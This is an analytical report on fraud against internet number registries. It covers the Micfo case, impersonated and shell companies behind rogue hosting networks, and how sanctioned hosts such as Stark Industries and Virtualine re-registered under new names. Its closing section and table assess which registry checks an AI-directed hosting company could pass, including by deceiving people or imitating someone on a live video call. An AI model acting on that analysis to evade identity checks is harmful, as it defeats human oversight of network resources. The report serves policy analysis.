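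On 1 May 2019 ARIN, Micfo and the companies signed a settlement. The American Arbitration Association's *Interim Award of Arbitrator* (2019) followed on 6 May, although ARIN dates the award to 1 May. The arbitrator found that the companies' contracts with ARIN were invalid and that, even if they were valid, the companies had materially breached them. The settlement contains no admission of wrongdoing, and nobody opposed ARIN's motion, so the arbitrator never had to weigh disputed evidence.

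ARIN took back 532,000 addresses from the Channel Partners. In a May 2019 press release, it referred to the return of all the addresses, but it let buyers keep those that Golestan had already sold. ARIN's general counsel explained in CircleID's *735k fraudulently obtained IP addresses have been revoked* (2019) that these addresses were now in other registries' regions and that ARIN had seen no evidence that the buyers knew of the fraud.

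The criminal trial, which opened on 15 November 2021, tested the evidence more thoroughly. The prosecution called eight witnesses in a day and a half, including a former Micfo employee and notary who said Golestan had told her to certify documents she knew were false. On the second day Golestan pleaded guilty, for himself and for Micfo, to all 20 counts of wire fraud. Stephen Ryan, a lawyer for ARIN, told KrebsOnSecurity that the notary's testimony led Golestan to change his plea. The appeals court's account points to a different problem, which was that Golestan's lawyers had repeatedly promised evidence that the Channel Partners were legally recognised entities and then could not produce it.

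A week later ARIN ended Micfo's own contract and revoked its remaining addresses. On 13 September 2023 the judge sentenced Golestan to five years in prison, ordered him and Micfo to forfeit $3.3 million, and awarded ARIN $76,978 in restitution. According to ARIN's *Micfo's Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison*, the judge attributed the long sentence to the elaborate deception and Golestan's attempts to intimidate witnesses. The appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2025, and Golestan's lawyer has asked the US Supreme Court to review the case.

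### Which check failed

ARIN's lawyers describe the Channel Partners as "legally registered but non-existent companies". If that is right, a check of state company registers would have found them all. The failed defence at trial leaves some doubt about whether all were properly registered, but ARIN had at least accepted that they existed.

The check on signatures clearly failed. ARIN never met the officers and relied on a notary to confirm that they were real. This only works if the notary is independent of the applicant, and at least one notary worked for Micfo. The assessment of need also failed, because ARIN was judging plans for businesses that did not exist.

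Because ARIN did not record owners, it also treated one man's 11 front companies as separate applicants, each with its own claim to addresses. Asking for owners' names might not have helped unless ARIN also checked their identities, since someone who invents officers can invent shareholders too.

A simpler check, such as a phone call, might have raised suspicion. When KrebsOnSecurity telephoned nearly a dozen of the front companies in 2019, most calls went unanswered or reached a full voicemail box. John Levine, a member of a committee that advises the internet's naming authority on security, told the site that for a long time ARIN had not been "very aggressive" about checking applications and transfers, though it had improved somewhat.

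### What ARIN changed

In 2019 ARIN's president, John Curran, promised more active investigation. ARIN introduced video calls and a dedicated integrity team only in 2025, and Sweeting justified them by citing a wider rise in identity theft and address hijacking. The calls do address the weakness Micfo exploited, because a made-up officer has no genuine photo ID to show.

Most applicants are never called. Radcliffe, who manages that team, reports in *Registry Integrity and Oversight* that ARIN received about 240 requests a month for new organisation records in 2025, and that staff passed about 35 of them, roughly one in seven, to his team. ARIN sensibly does not publish its criteria for these referrals, so outsiders can't tell whether a company like the Channel Partners would meet them. A shelf company might look safer than a genuine start-up because it has been on the register for years.

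Applicants abandoned 29% of the requests that reached Radcliffe's team. According to BTW Media, he told an ARIN meeting in 2025 that these applicants had generally missed the call, but that he had no figures yet. Some may have been dishonest applicants deterred by the call, while others may have been honest ones who found the process tiresome or no longer needed the addresses. ARIN had completed 62 reviews by 30 May 2025. Of these, 58 were successful and applicants abandoned or withdrew the other four, so ARIN reported no outright refusals.

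### Impostors who use a genuine firm's name

Metaspinner net GmbH is a software company in Hamburg. In April 2025 a network, AS209800, appeared under its name in the RIPE Database, and it soon hosted a lot of malware. Recorded Future, a cyber threat intelligence company, examined the network in a November 2025 report on its upstream provider, the German company aurologic.

Recorded Future suspected that the software company had nothing to do with the network. The network's web domain was registered only a week before its number, and the website shared a server with sites linked to a rogue host called Virtualine. The contact address was a virtual office in London, although the real company is in Hamburg. By 10 November the real company had supplied evidence that somebody had used its identity fraudulently.

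The evidence included a falsified end-user agreement, the contract between a customer and its sponsoring LIR. Recorded Future concluded that a basic comparison with public company documents could have prevented the registration. The RIPE NCC receives a copy of the contract, so both it and the sponsor should have had the chance to notice.

The German register lists a company's managing directors, so an invented name would stand out in such a comparison. If the impostor had signed as a real director, the name would match, and the sponsor would have to check the signer's identity document or contact the firm using contact details it had found independently. An impostor who applied to the RIPE NCC directly might never have to show an identity document.

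On 16 October 2025, the twelve prefixes that AS209800 had been using (3,072 addresses) moved to an organisation called Lanedo Datacenter. Recorded Future has high confidence that the same people were also impersonating Lanedo GmbH, a real software consultancy in Hamburg, after the first network had attracted too much attention. It also found a network registered in January 2025 in the name of VSVK Onderhoud, a Dutch construction company with no internet business.

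The RIPE NCC now publishes registration numbers, so an impostor's record would show the genuine firm's number, which could make the network look respectable. But anyone with doubts could use the number to find the firm and ask it, and a company could search the database for networks registered in its name without its knowledge.

An impersonation victim can prove that the application was false, but must first find out about it. A construction company like VSVK Onderhoud has little reason to read the RIPE Database, and security researchers, not the company, reported the case.

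### Real companies with hidden controllers

*BtHoster*, a 2025 study by the French security firm Intrinsec, began with attacks on the firm's honeypots, decoy machines that let researchers record what attackers do. In about a month, more than a million attacks came from Skynet Network Ltd, a UK-registered network with only three prefixes of 256 addresses each. It ranked ninth among all the networks attacking the honeypots, on a list that also included a national telecoms group and large cloud providers.

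Intrinsec concluded with high confidence that a rogue host called BtHoster operated this network and a second one, Inside Network Ltd, also registered in the UK. It believes shell companies registered both. BtHoster advertises on a Russian-speaking criminal forum and rents out servers set up in advance to scan the internet for vulnerable machines.

Direct evidence links the second network, Inside Network, to BtHoster. Its website listed BtHoster's Telegram account as its contact, and its only prefix had previously belonged to a network called BtHoster Ltd.

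Intrinsec connects Skynet Network to BtHoster through a third company, Limited Network Ltd. Limited Network's website used an address in Inside Network's prefix and sent visitors to BtHoster's Telegram account. Skynet Network announces one of Limited Network's prefixes, and its scanning matches the service that BtHoster sells. But networks often announce prefixes for unrelated customers, so this link is weaker than the one to Inside Network, and "high confidence" seems generous.

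The study contains no evidence that anyone gave the registry false papers. The companies appear in the UK register, and the RIPE NCC could have verified every document it asked for. BtHoster was already notorious among specialists. In November 2023 a member of Spamhaus wrote on a RIPE mailing list that networks should block all of BtHoster's traffic, and about three months later Inside Network received its number. A name check would not have connected the two, because the new company did not use BtHoster's name.

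Almost all the evidence appeared after registration, when the network had a website, neighbouring networks and a prefix with a history. The RIPE NCC could look at some of this evidence, since a prefix's routing history is public. But it would have no clear ground for acting under current rules, because Inside Network was not obliged to say who controlled it. According to Intrinsec, an operator's first network usually ends up on blocklists, and the same addresses then reappear under a new shell company in the UK or in an offshore territory such as Seychelles.

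Recorded Future found a similar case in Femo IT Solutions, a UK company with two prefixes and one of the highest concentrations of malicious servers for its size. Recorded Future is highly confident that a rogue host called Defhost controls the company. Such judgments can be wrong. Researchers often use a shared street address as a clue, but it proves very little alone, because a virtual office in central London may serve hundreds of honest companies.

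| Case | What was false | Check that might have caught it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micfo's Channel Partners | The officers, their affidavits and the stated need | Photo ID for every signer | ARIN's review of transfer requests |
| The network in metaspinner's name | The claim to act for the firm | Comparison with company documents, or a message to the firm | Researchers tracking malware |
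| The companies linked to BtHoster | Possibly nothing | A duty to declare owners, if the company answered truthfully | Attacks on honeypots and shared infrastructure |

### What national company registers verify

A registry that checks a company against a national register learns only what that register contains. Until recently, Companies House, the UK register, largely accepted what people filed without verifying it. This and the low cost of forming a company help explain why UK shell companies appear so often in researchers' reports.

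The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers to question and reject filings, and introduced compulsory identity checks. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity through a government service or an authorised agent such as an accountant. People with significant control must do the same. These are, broadly, people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise control the company. Existing directors must confirm their identity when their company files its annual statement during a transition year that ends in November 2026.

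These checks should make a British version of the Channel Partners much harder to create, because an invented director can't pass them. They would do less about Example Hosting if Ms A had formed it in London, because she and Mr B are who they say they are and would both pass. The law would also require the company to name C, because C controls it, and leaving C out would be a crime. But Companies House verifies the identity of the people it is told about, and a successful check on Mr B would not reveal that somebody else controls the company.

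The reform still helps a registry such as the RIPE NCC, which can now place more trust in directors whom Companies House has verified. Previously, the directors on a UK extract might not have existed. The reform also gives investigators a real person to question. However, operators can respond by forming companies outside the UK.

The United States has moved the other way. Its states register companies, and many ask for little information. Delaware, for example, does not require a limited liability company to list its owners when it forms. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to fill this gap. The act would have required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register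 to do business in a state still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

Under that rule, the Delaware version of Example Hosting reports neither Mr B nor C to the federal government. The original law would not have helped ARIN much anyway, because the database was confidential and open mainly to law enforcement, regulators and banks. To find out who owned an American applicant, ARIN would have to ask the applicant and check the answer itself. A state certificate would prove that the company existed, as it presumably did for at least some of the Channel Partners.

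### What registries publish about detected fraud

ARIN accepts fraud reports from anyone. It may respond by reversing a change to its records, locking them, reviewing the holder or going to the police, according to ARIN's *Working Together to Prevent Number Resource Fraud* (2020). It publishes short findings every quarter without naming the people who made the reports. The table compares the first three quarters of 2026 with the first quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

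| Quarter | Reports received | Outside the scope of ARIN's process | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 43 | 36 | 7 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 59 | 51 | 8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 39 | 31 | 8 |

Most reports outside ARIN's scope are complaints about hacking, spam or phishing by a network's users. ARIN tells the people who send such reports that it cannot act on them.

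The other cases vary. In the 2025 quarter, ARIN (2025) investigated an account that an intruder might have taken over, found that its holder had abandoned the registrations, and deactivated them. In 2024, ARIN (2024) could not confirm a report that an organisation was using its resources outside the region, but kept the report on file in case the organisation asked for more resources.

Some of the reports concern the same problem as the Micfo case. ARIN (2023) was investigating a single entity that had used several organisation records to join the IPv4 waiting list. In early 2026, ARIN (2026) opened investigations into two groups of organisations under common control that had allegedly evaded the rules on the waiting list and the reserved addresses. Later that year it received five reports of suspected fraudulent organisations or registration details. In each case, outsiders had noticed the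 suspicious pattern and told ARIN.

When ARIN published its results for 2026, it listed 18 of the 28 reports within its scope as still under investigation. Of the ten closed reports, five concerned unauthorised routing, and those routes disappeared. Another four were complaints about contact details that turned out to work. In the last, ARIN explained the history of an AS number. ARIN had therefore not yet confirmed a fraudulent company from that year's reports.

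The published figures do not cover everything ARIN finds. In 2021 it disclosed that it had referred another man and his companies to the authorities for improperly seeking addresses from it, and that somebody was using related addresses for child sexual abuse material. It did not name him, so outsiders cannot follow the case. ARIN says it sometimes cannot share details for legal reasons.

BTW Media, citing the RIPE NCC's annual report, says the registry blocked nine membership applications and issued six warnings in 2024, then blocked one and issued 13 warnings in 2025. Staff may have issued warnings in cases they would previously have refused, so the fall in refusals does not show that fewer applicants lied.

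### Why the counts do not measure what registries miss

The 28 reports in nine months are a poor guide to how common fraud is, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and reported. ARIN serves about 40,000 organisations, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so the reports would come to under 0.1% of them.

The Micfo case shows how far detected fraud can differ from actual fraud. The fraud began in February 2014, and ARIN discovered it in late 2018. An accurate count of detected fraud for 2015, 2016 or 2017 would have included none of the Channel Partners, although they obtained hundreds of thousands of addresses during the scheme. Once ARIN found them, they would have counted as one case, or perhaps 11, in a single year. Fraud would have appeared to surge just as ARIN was stopping it.

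The counts also depend on how much effort a registry puts into investigating violations. By the end of May 2025, the new integrity team had completed 23 cases about misuse of the addresses that ARIN reserves for networks moving to IPv6, and another 286 were waiting for review. If ARIN hired more staff and worked through the queue, its published number of violations would probably jump even if misuse had not increased.

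Hidden controllers are the least likely to be counted, because nobody has a reason to report a company like Example Hosting to the registry. If its customers attack people, the victims will complain about the attacks, and ARIN would classify those complaints as outside its scope.

Registries could measure some of the fraud they miss. ARIN does not need a reason to review a holder, so it could fully audit a random sample of new holders. If it audited 300 and found no fraud, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of new holders were committing fraud that its audits can detect. ARIN completed 12 such reviews in the first five months of 2025. At that rate, 300 would take about ten years.

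It would be easier for the RIPE NCC to take the companies named in outside reports, such as those by Intrinsec and Recorded Future, and count how many its own staff had already flagged when each report came out. If staff had flagged three out of 20, that would suggest the checks miss most networks of this kind. The estimate would apply only to networks whose activity was conspicuous enough for researchers to notice. Neither the researchers nor the RIPE NCC would catch a company that hid its controller and drew little attention.

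## Does losing its registration stop a rogue host?

When a registry discovers a rogue host, the most it can do is withdraw the host's number and addresses, which also ends the host's routing certificates. The host goes offline only if its upstream providers stop announcing its prefixes. Many providers check a customer's prefixes against the registries' databases and would probably stop, but the registry cannot make them. The host can also apply for a new number in another company's name, or rent addresses from someone else.

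In 2025, the RIPE NCC ended no memberships over abuse by members' customers, so there are few recent cases of a registry trying to stop a rogue host this way. Three rogue hosts that came under pressure from governments provide more evidence. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, the US sanctioned Aeza six weeks later, and the FBI seized Virtualine's website in October 2026.

### How Stark Industries changed its name

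Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, formed Stark Industries Solutions Ltd in the UK on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes Stark as a pass-through company whose server customers were in effect dealing with PQ Hosting, the brothers' business in Moldova. Ivan Neculiti called Stark a "white label" brand for resellers. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) soon used Stark's network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and the criminal group FIN7 used it too.

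Recorded Future reconstructed what happened next, mostly from old entries in the RIPE Database:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | UFO Hosting, a Russian company three weeks old, first appears in the RIPE Database |
| 13 April | Most of the prefixes that UFO Hosting takes over from Stark move to it |
| 8 May | The Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked EU document, that the EU plans to sanction the brothers |
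| 13 May | A new member account appears for a Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus |
| 16 May | Stark's number, AS44477, now belongs to PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and both brothers |
| 28 May | A record appears for WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
| 29 May | PQ Hosting announces that a new business, THE.Hosting, has taken over everything, and prefixes start to move to WorkTitans |
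| 23–24 June | WorkTitans gets its own member account and a new number, AS209847 |

The move to UFO Hosting came before the leak. Recorded Future is highly confident that it was meant to keep Russian customers online whatever the EU did, though giving Russian customers to a Russian company could also have been an ordinary business decision. The steps from 13 May are hard to explain without the leak.

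None of these steps required the operators to move a server. Recorded Future traced one block of 256 addresses whose registered user changed from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus and then to WorkTitans. A host that rented everything would have had to persuade its suppliers to accept each new name. Stark's operators had their own network number and member account, so they could do much of the reorganising themselves, although having its own registration also made the host easier to block.

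### What the RIPE NCC could have refused

No sanctions were in force when PQ Hosting Plus took over Stark's number, so checking names against sanctions lists would have found nothing. A news report about a draft list is not a ground for refusal under the RIPE NCC's rules. A week later, the RIPE NCC would have had to block the transfer, because a sanctioned holder cannot transfer its resources. The leak of the draft list gave the brothers twelve days to make the transfer before the sanctions took effect.

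After 20 May the RIPE NCC had to decide whether the sanctions covered PQ Hosting Plus. The EU probably had not listed PQ Hosting itself. Recorded Future, which reproduces the names on the list, says that the EU mentioned the company several times without listing it, although KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the EU had sanctioned it. An EU asset freeze also covers what a listed person owns or controls, so proof that the brothers controlled PQ Hosting Plus would probably have been enough to freeze its registration. According to KrebsOnSecurity, one sign of the connection was a phone number reused from the original PQ Hosting.

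The RIPE NCC doesn't appear to have frozen any of the successors for long, if at all. None of the 41 holders it listed as frozen or on hold in July 2026 was registered in Moldova, the Netherlands or the UK. The companies may have convinced the RIPE NCC that the brothers had left, or they may no longer have held anything there that it could freeze.

WorkTitans first appeared in the database as an ordinary organisation, in a record that listed only the host's own account as its editor. The RIPE NCC's account appears on the second record, from June, so the RIPE NCC probably did not examine the company until then. The company's papers were in order. KrebsOnSecurity obtained an incorporation document dating WorkTitans to 2019, though the Dutch investigators later called it newly established. WorkTitans' only shareholder was another Dutch company, which KrebsOnSecurity linked through a phone number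 to the man who had founded WorkTitans. Neither he nor the two companies were on the sanctions list.

By then there was also evidence that should have raised questions:

- PQ Hosting had publicly announced the handover to THE.Hosting, and THE.Hosting's terms of use had named WorkTitans as the company behind it.
- WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment agency. Its website said little, and its page for job vacancies did not work.
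- One private e-mail address appeared in the database accounts that controlled the records of PQ Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting. Recorded Future traced it to a Russian network operator linked to a company that sells help with RIPE registrations.

A simple search of the RIPE NCC's own database would have found the e-mail address. Together with the announcement, the address would have justified an audit, though it isn't proof, because an agent who handles paperwork for many unrelated clients would leave the same trace. The RIPE NCC can put a holder on hold until it supplies documents.

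The application also raises doubts about the need test. WorkTitans' registered routing policy named ten networks it would exchange routes with, but KrebsOnSecurity reported in September 2025 that WorkTitans reached the internet solely through MIRhosting, a Dutch hosting company. If the report is right, the policy listed connections that the network was not using, and the RIPE NCC had little means of noticing this at the time of the application.

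Refusing WorkTitans in June would have denied it a new number, but it would not have taken the network offline. AS44477 still worked, and traffic from it continued for months.

### Traffic before and after the sanctions

Two security companies measured this traffic with sensors that record unsolicited connections from the internet. Most of these connections are scans, in which a machine tries many addresses in search of weaknesses. GreyNoise compared the two numbers, and ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* follows them until after the Dutch raid.

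| Period | AS44477 (Stark, then PQ Hosting Plus) | AS209847 (WorkTitans) |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Scans all summer. On 30 August ELLIO counts over 7,300 addresses in one day | ELLIO first sees it on 5 August |
| Late August to October 2025 | Falls sharply in the week of 20 October | Rises from 25 August |
| November and December 2025 | Almost nothing after 10 November | More than two million scanning sessions a month |
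| 18–20 May 2026, during and after the raid | Nothing | 20, 28 and 32 addresses on successive days |
| 26 May 2026 | No routes left | 484 IPv4 blocks still announced |

The old number was busiest three months after the sanctions, and it went quiet only when the operators had a replacement running. GreyNoise found almost the same kinds of scanning from both numbers. Of the 35 commercial VPN services (which hide a user's address) it had seen on the old number, 24 moved to the new one and 11 did not, while nine others joined. The host may have lost some customers in the move, but it soon found others.

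Neither company's summary gives traffic levels for the months before May 2025, so the summaries can't show whether the sanctions reduced the traffic. GreyNoise thinks the high number of addresses in August and September came partly from an attempt to evade detection, so the record day on 30 August may reflect technique more than volume. Scanning is only part of what customers did with the servers, and ELLIO believes at least some of the scanning came from a customer unconnected with NoName057(16).

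The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed data on pro-Russian attacks against Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025, six months after the sanctions. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it found that the attackers had used the networks of WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any others.

### What the Dutch raid achieved

According to DutchNews' *Two Dutch men arrested for aiding Russian cyberattacks* (2026), FIOD, the Dutch agency that investigates financial crime, arrested two men on 18 May 2026 and seized more than 800 servers from data centres in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. It also searched three business premises in Enschede and Almere, and seized laptops, phones and business records.

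Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* reports that FIOD believes WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned parties and that the 57-year-old suspect was its director and indirect sole shareholder. The other suspect, aged 39, is the director and sole shareholder of a second firm that connected the servers to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity identifies this firm as MIRhosting. The suspected offence is making economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to parties under EU sanctions.

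After the raid, THE.Hosting told customers that data on the seized servers could not be recovered, and MIRhosting said it had paused its services to WorkTitans. Yet ELLIO's sensors recorded scanning from AS209847 at its normal daily rate on the day of the raid and for a week afterwards. By 26 May, about a third of the ranges the network had used in the previous 90 days had disappeared from global routing, and none had reappeared under another AS number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk rather than relocated.

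Oddly, the network survived the loss of both its servers and its main supplier. Either MIRhosting's pause did not cover routing, or WorkTitans had by then connected to a second upstream provider. WorkTitans must also have had machines that FIOD did not reach, perhaps in other countries.

Dutch prosecutors could have sought an order to change the host's registration. The RIPE NCC requires a binding order under Dutch law before it makes such a change, and the host, the prosecutors and the registry were all Dutch. None of the reports on the raid mentions an order. Investigators may not have thought of it, or may have preferred to watch the remaining traffic. Prosecutors would also have had to justify the harm to innocent customers. An order would have given upstream providers that follow the registry's database a reason to drop the remaining 484 blocks.

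The authorities questioned and released both suspects, who remain under suspicion, according to CNews (2026), a Russian trade publication. The Functional Prosecution Office, which handles financial and environmental crime, leads the case, according to VPN Central's *Dutch authorities seize 800 servers in Russia-linked hosting investigation*. Later reports mention no trial or verdict.

MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions, and he told de Volkskrant that he ended all services to the Neculiti brothers when the sanctions took effect. The RIPE Database shows addresses moving to WorkTitans only from 29 May 2025, but a company can hand over machines and customers before it updates such records. Even an early handover would be a weak defence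 if the brothers kept earning from the business or directing it afterwards, and the seized records may show whether they did.

### Aeza after the US sanctions

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian rogue host, on 1 July 2025. It also named two affiliated companies and four people, according to a post republished by HEAL Security. Aeza's customers included ransomware operators, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, and sellers of password-stealing malware.

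Silent Push, a company that sells early warnings about malicious networks, reported on 20 July that Aeza's addresses were moving to AS211522. A registry had allocated this number on 10 July, nine days after the sanctions, and it grew unusually fast to over 2,100 addresses. At least one block of 256 addresses had been announced from both an Aeza number and the new one. Silent Push had not determined whether Aeza had rebranded or somebody else was involved.

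Nine days is fast but does not prove the registry was careless, since the application may have been made before the sanctions. US sanctions do not bind the RIPE NCC, so if the new number came from there, a match with the US list alone would not have required a refusal. The US measures probably had more effect on Aeza's payments and its dealings with American suppliers.

In November 2025 Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* named Aeza among the networks that bought connections or data-centre space from aurologic, a German provider. Virtualine was also an aurologic customer. An upstream provider that keeps selling to a rogue host may matter more to it than a clean record at the registry.

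### Virtualine's offer of another shell company

On 27 October 2026 American prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized virtualine.net. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine also used the names Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. In 2024 Virtualine told a user of a criminal forum that it allowed all illegal activities except child abuse material and terrorism. But prosecutors say it kept hosting a forum that sold sexual images of minors, despite notices from police in three countries, a child protection body and a victim's lawyer.

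Recorded Future had already linked the Lanedo name to the people who impersonated the software firm metaspinner, and the prosecutors' list now ties it to Virtualine. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* reports that by February 2026, Silent Push had seen addresses move from a rogue host called Railnet to a newly registered network called Omegatech, where it also found Virtualine.

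In March 2026 Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan". If law enforcement made an official request about a customer on the plan, the customer would move to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine, after which the server is reactivated". The announcement gives no example of a customer who used the plan. If the offer was real, Virtualine already had other companies ready, so a registry that removed one of them would cause only a short interruption, and the few days it takes to get a new number would not matter.

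In the same operation that seized the website, Dutch police took dozens of servers from a data centre in Limburg (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*). Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* adds that this took hundreds of virtual servers offline and gave the police data on more than 3,000 customers, and that the FBI and German police seized cryptocurrency. The customer data may include few identifying details, since TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* reports that such hosts seldom ask customers who they are. The TechRadar article also says that no arrests had been announced.

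Within hours Virtualine published an open letter on a second domain, virtualine.org, disputing the allegations and saying that rebranding and building a new website might take a day or less. The network was in worse shape than the letter suggested. Silent Push could still reach parts of Omegatech, but only a very small share of other networks still had a route to it. WorkTitans fared better after the May raid, with 484 address blocks still in the global routing table.

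The upstream providers may account for the difference. Lumen, a large American network operator, helped the investigators in the Virtualine case, and providers dropping the network would explain its low visibility. But Help Net Security does not say who withdrew the routes or whether a registry did anything.

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, also judged that the operation had disrupted Virtualine without shutting it down, because customers might still reach the machines. By TRM's count, Virtualine received close to a fifth of the illicit money flowing to the rogue hosts TRM tracks, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). Closing Virtualine for good would therefore matter much more than closing an average rogue host.

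A new website would be weak evidence that Virtualine had recovered, because anybody can copy a brand, including a fraudster who wants to collect deposits from Virtualine's old customers. Wes (2026), writing for the security firm AlphaHunt in *The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, suggests asking whether the host has restored a known previous customer. That takes working servers, addresses and somebody willing to carry the traffic.

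### How fast a new number comes

A November 2025 advisory from CISA and its partners says a rogue host can get a new AS number from a registry within two to five business days of requesting one. The advisory gives no source for the figure, but it is plausible, since ARIN answers requests for new organisation records within two business days and WorkTitans got its AS number one day after its member account appeared.

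The figure leaves out the time needed to find a company to apply in, and the time needed to move customers:

| Host | What happened to it | New number | What observers saw later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, 20 May 2025 | 35 days later, though its old number had already changed owner | Scanning continued and moved to the new number by November |
| Aeza | US sanctions, 1 July 2025 | 9 days later | A German provider still served it in November |
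| WorkTitans | Dutch raid, 18 May 2026 | None in the first 8 days | A third of its recent ranges gone, the rest still scanning |
| Virtualine | Seizures announced 27 October 2026 | None reported in the first week | Parts of the network reachable, with very low visibility |

Stark's operators took about five months from the sanctions to leave the old number, because nobody forced them to hurry. If the RIPE NCC had withdrawn AS44477 on 20 May, the operators would have had to announce the same addresses from another number within days. The two-to-five-day figure suggests they could have done so. Withdrawing the addresses too would have hurt them more, because a number costs little to replace, but a host that loses thousands of addresses has to buy or rent others, and some of those will already be on blocklists.

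### How many rogue hosts return

Silent Push counted 50 rogue hosts that lost their AS numbers in the twelve months to October 2026. This is the best available figure for how often hosts lose them, but Help Net Security, which reported the count, does not give the number of hosts Silent Push was tracking or how many of the 50 came back.

The count also doesn't distinguish hosts that a registry expelled from those that lost their numbers in other ways. Most of the closures that the RIPE NCC initiates are for unpaid fees, so some of the 50 may have stopped paying for a number that everybody was blocking. Sponsors may have ended their contracts with others. A host that abandons a worthless number loses very little.

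Nobody appears to have published a study of what share return. Researchers would have to follow all 50 for perhaps a year, look for each host's former customers on other networks, and note how long they were offline. If 40 were back within a month, withdrawal would be a nuisance, but if 40 never returned, it would be a powerful sanction and there would be a much stronger case for registries to use it more often.

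The closest evidence concerns a host that relied mostly on rented machines. Intel 471 looked at the customers of yalishanda, an operator whose service it had traced across 19 hosting companies. The US, the UK and Australia sanctioned his companies in November 2025, and his service broke down in late April 2026, when he was facing criminal proceedings in Moscow. Of the 2,240 customer domains on Intel 471's list from before the breakdown, 1,439 (64%) were still active in June, and 1,156 of those still used infrastructure that Intel 471 attributed to him.

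About half of the original domains were still working on the old machines two months after the operator had gone. Intel 471 suggests that somebody else may have been running the service, or that customers' existing set-ups kept working. Some of the 36% that disappeared would have gone without the breakdown, because criminals abandon phishing domains all the time. A comparison with another host's domains over the same two months would have shown how many normally disappear.

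### Who does the counting

Nearly all of these measurements come from companies that sell protection against malicious networks, including Recorded Future, Silent Push, GreyNoise, ELLIO and Intel 471. Their customers pay to learn where rogue hosts have moved, so the companies benefit from finding that hosts reappear quickly under new numbers. They also have little to write about when a host closes for good, so published cases probably overstate the share of hosts that survive.

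There is also an opposite bias, because the companies might not recognize a host that came back under a new name with new addresses and different customers, and would count it as gone. Silent Push's white paper describes a surge in the number of rogue hosts worldwide. Some of these may be old hosts under new names, and others may be former resellers, like those Intel 471 found setting up on their own after yalishanda's service failed.

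The government advisory is not independent of Silent Push, which contributed to it and whose research it cites for related claims. Press reports that quote the two-to-five-day figure next to Silent Push's count of 50 may therefore be relying partly on the same people twice. The police and the registries could supply better evidence. FIOD has the business records of WorkTitans, Dutch police have Virtualine's customer data, and the RIPE NCC knows why each number in its region was withdrawn.

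### What it costs to start again

Registration fees are too small to deter anyone who earns money from hosting. A new member of the RIPE NCC pays at most a few thousand euros in its first year, and a sponsored customer pays much less. One new competitor to yalishanda charges $80 for each domain it protects, so a few dozen sales would cover a new member's first-year fees.

Losing customers' trust may hurt a rogue host more than losing its registration. When yalishanda's service failed, a customer complained on a criminal forum, the forum banned yalishanda, and regular customers left. Intel 471 thinks some left because they had lost confidence in him, not because their sites were down. WorkTitans had to tell its customers that their data was gone. A host that sells reliability to criminals can't easily explain such failures, and a new company name doesn't help, because old customers need to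 know who is behind it before they come back.

Some customers gave up on rogue hosts altogether. Of the 283 yalishanda domains that were active on other infrastructure in June, 84 had moved to Cloudflare, an American company that serves a large share of the world's websites. Intel 471 notes that these customers accepted a greater risk of detection. CISA and its partners want more customers to move to ordinary providers, because those providers answer complaints and court orders.

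## Could an AI-directed company pass the checks?

A rogue host can replace a lost registration in a few days for a modest fee, as long as somebody can apply under another name. Human operators have hired people to apply, made up identities and stolen real ones. An AI system directing a hosting company would also need a name to apply under. Some registry checks require a person to appear on camera, some require only a person's name, and some require only correct documents.

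### Which checks need a human

| Check | What it needs | AI system with a hired signatory | AI system with no knowing helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check on a private individual (RIPE NCC) | A body and a genuine identity document | The signatory passes and becomes the holder | Needs a deceived person or a forgery that defeats the check |
| Entry in a state's company register | Correct papers | Passes | Passes if the company exists |
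| Signature for a company (both registries) | A name and a position | Passes | An invented or stolen name may pass if staff ask for no identity document |
| Video call with photo ID (ARIN, flagged requests) | A body, live | Passes | Needs a deceived person or a convincing live imitation |
| Sanctions comparison (RIPE NCC) | A name that is not on a list | Passes | Passes |
| Routing policy and network plans (RIPE NCC) | Correct papers | Passes | Passes |
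| Payment of fees | An account, usually at a bank that has identified its holder | Passes with the company's account | Needs a deceived person, or a sponsor that accepts other payment |
| Yearly test of the abuse contact | A working mailbox | Passes | Passes |

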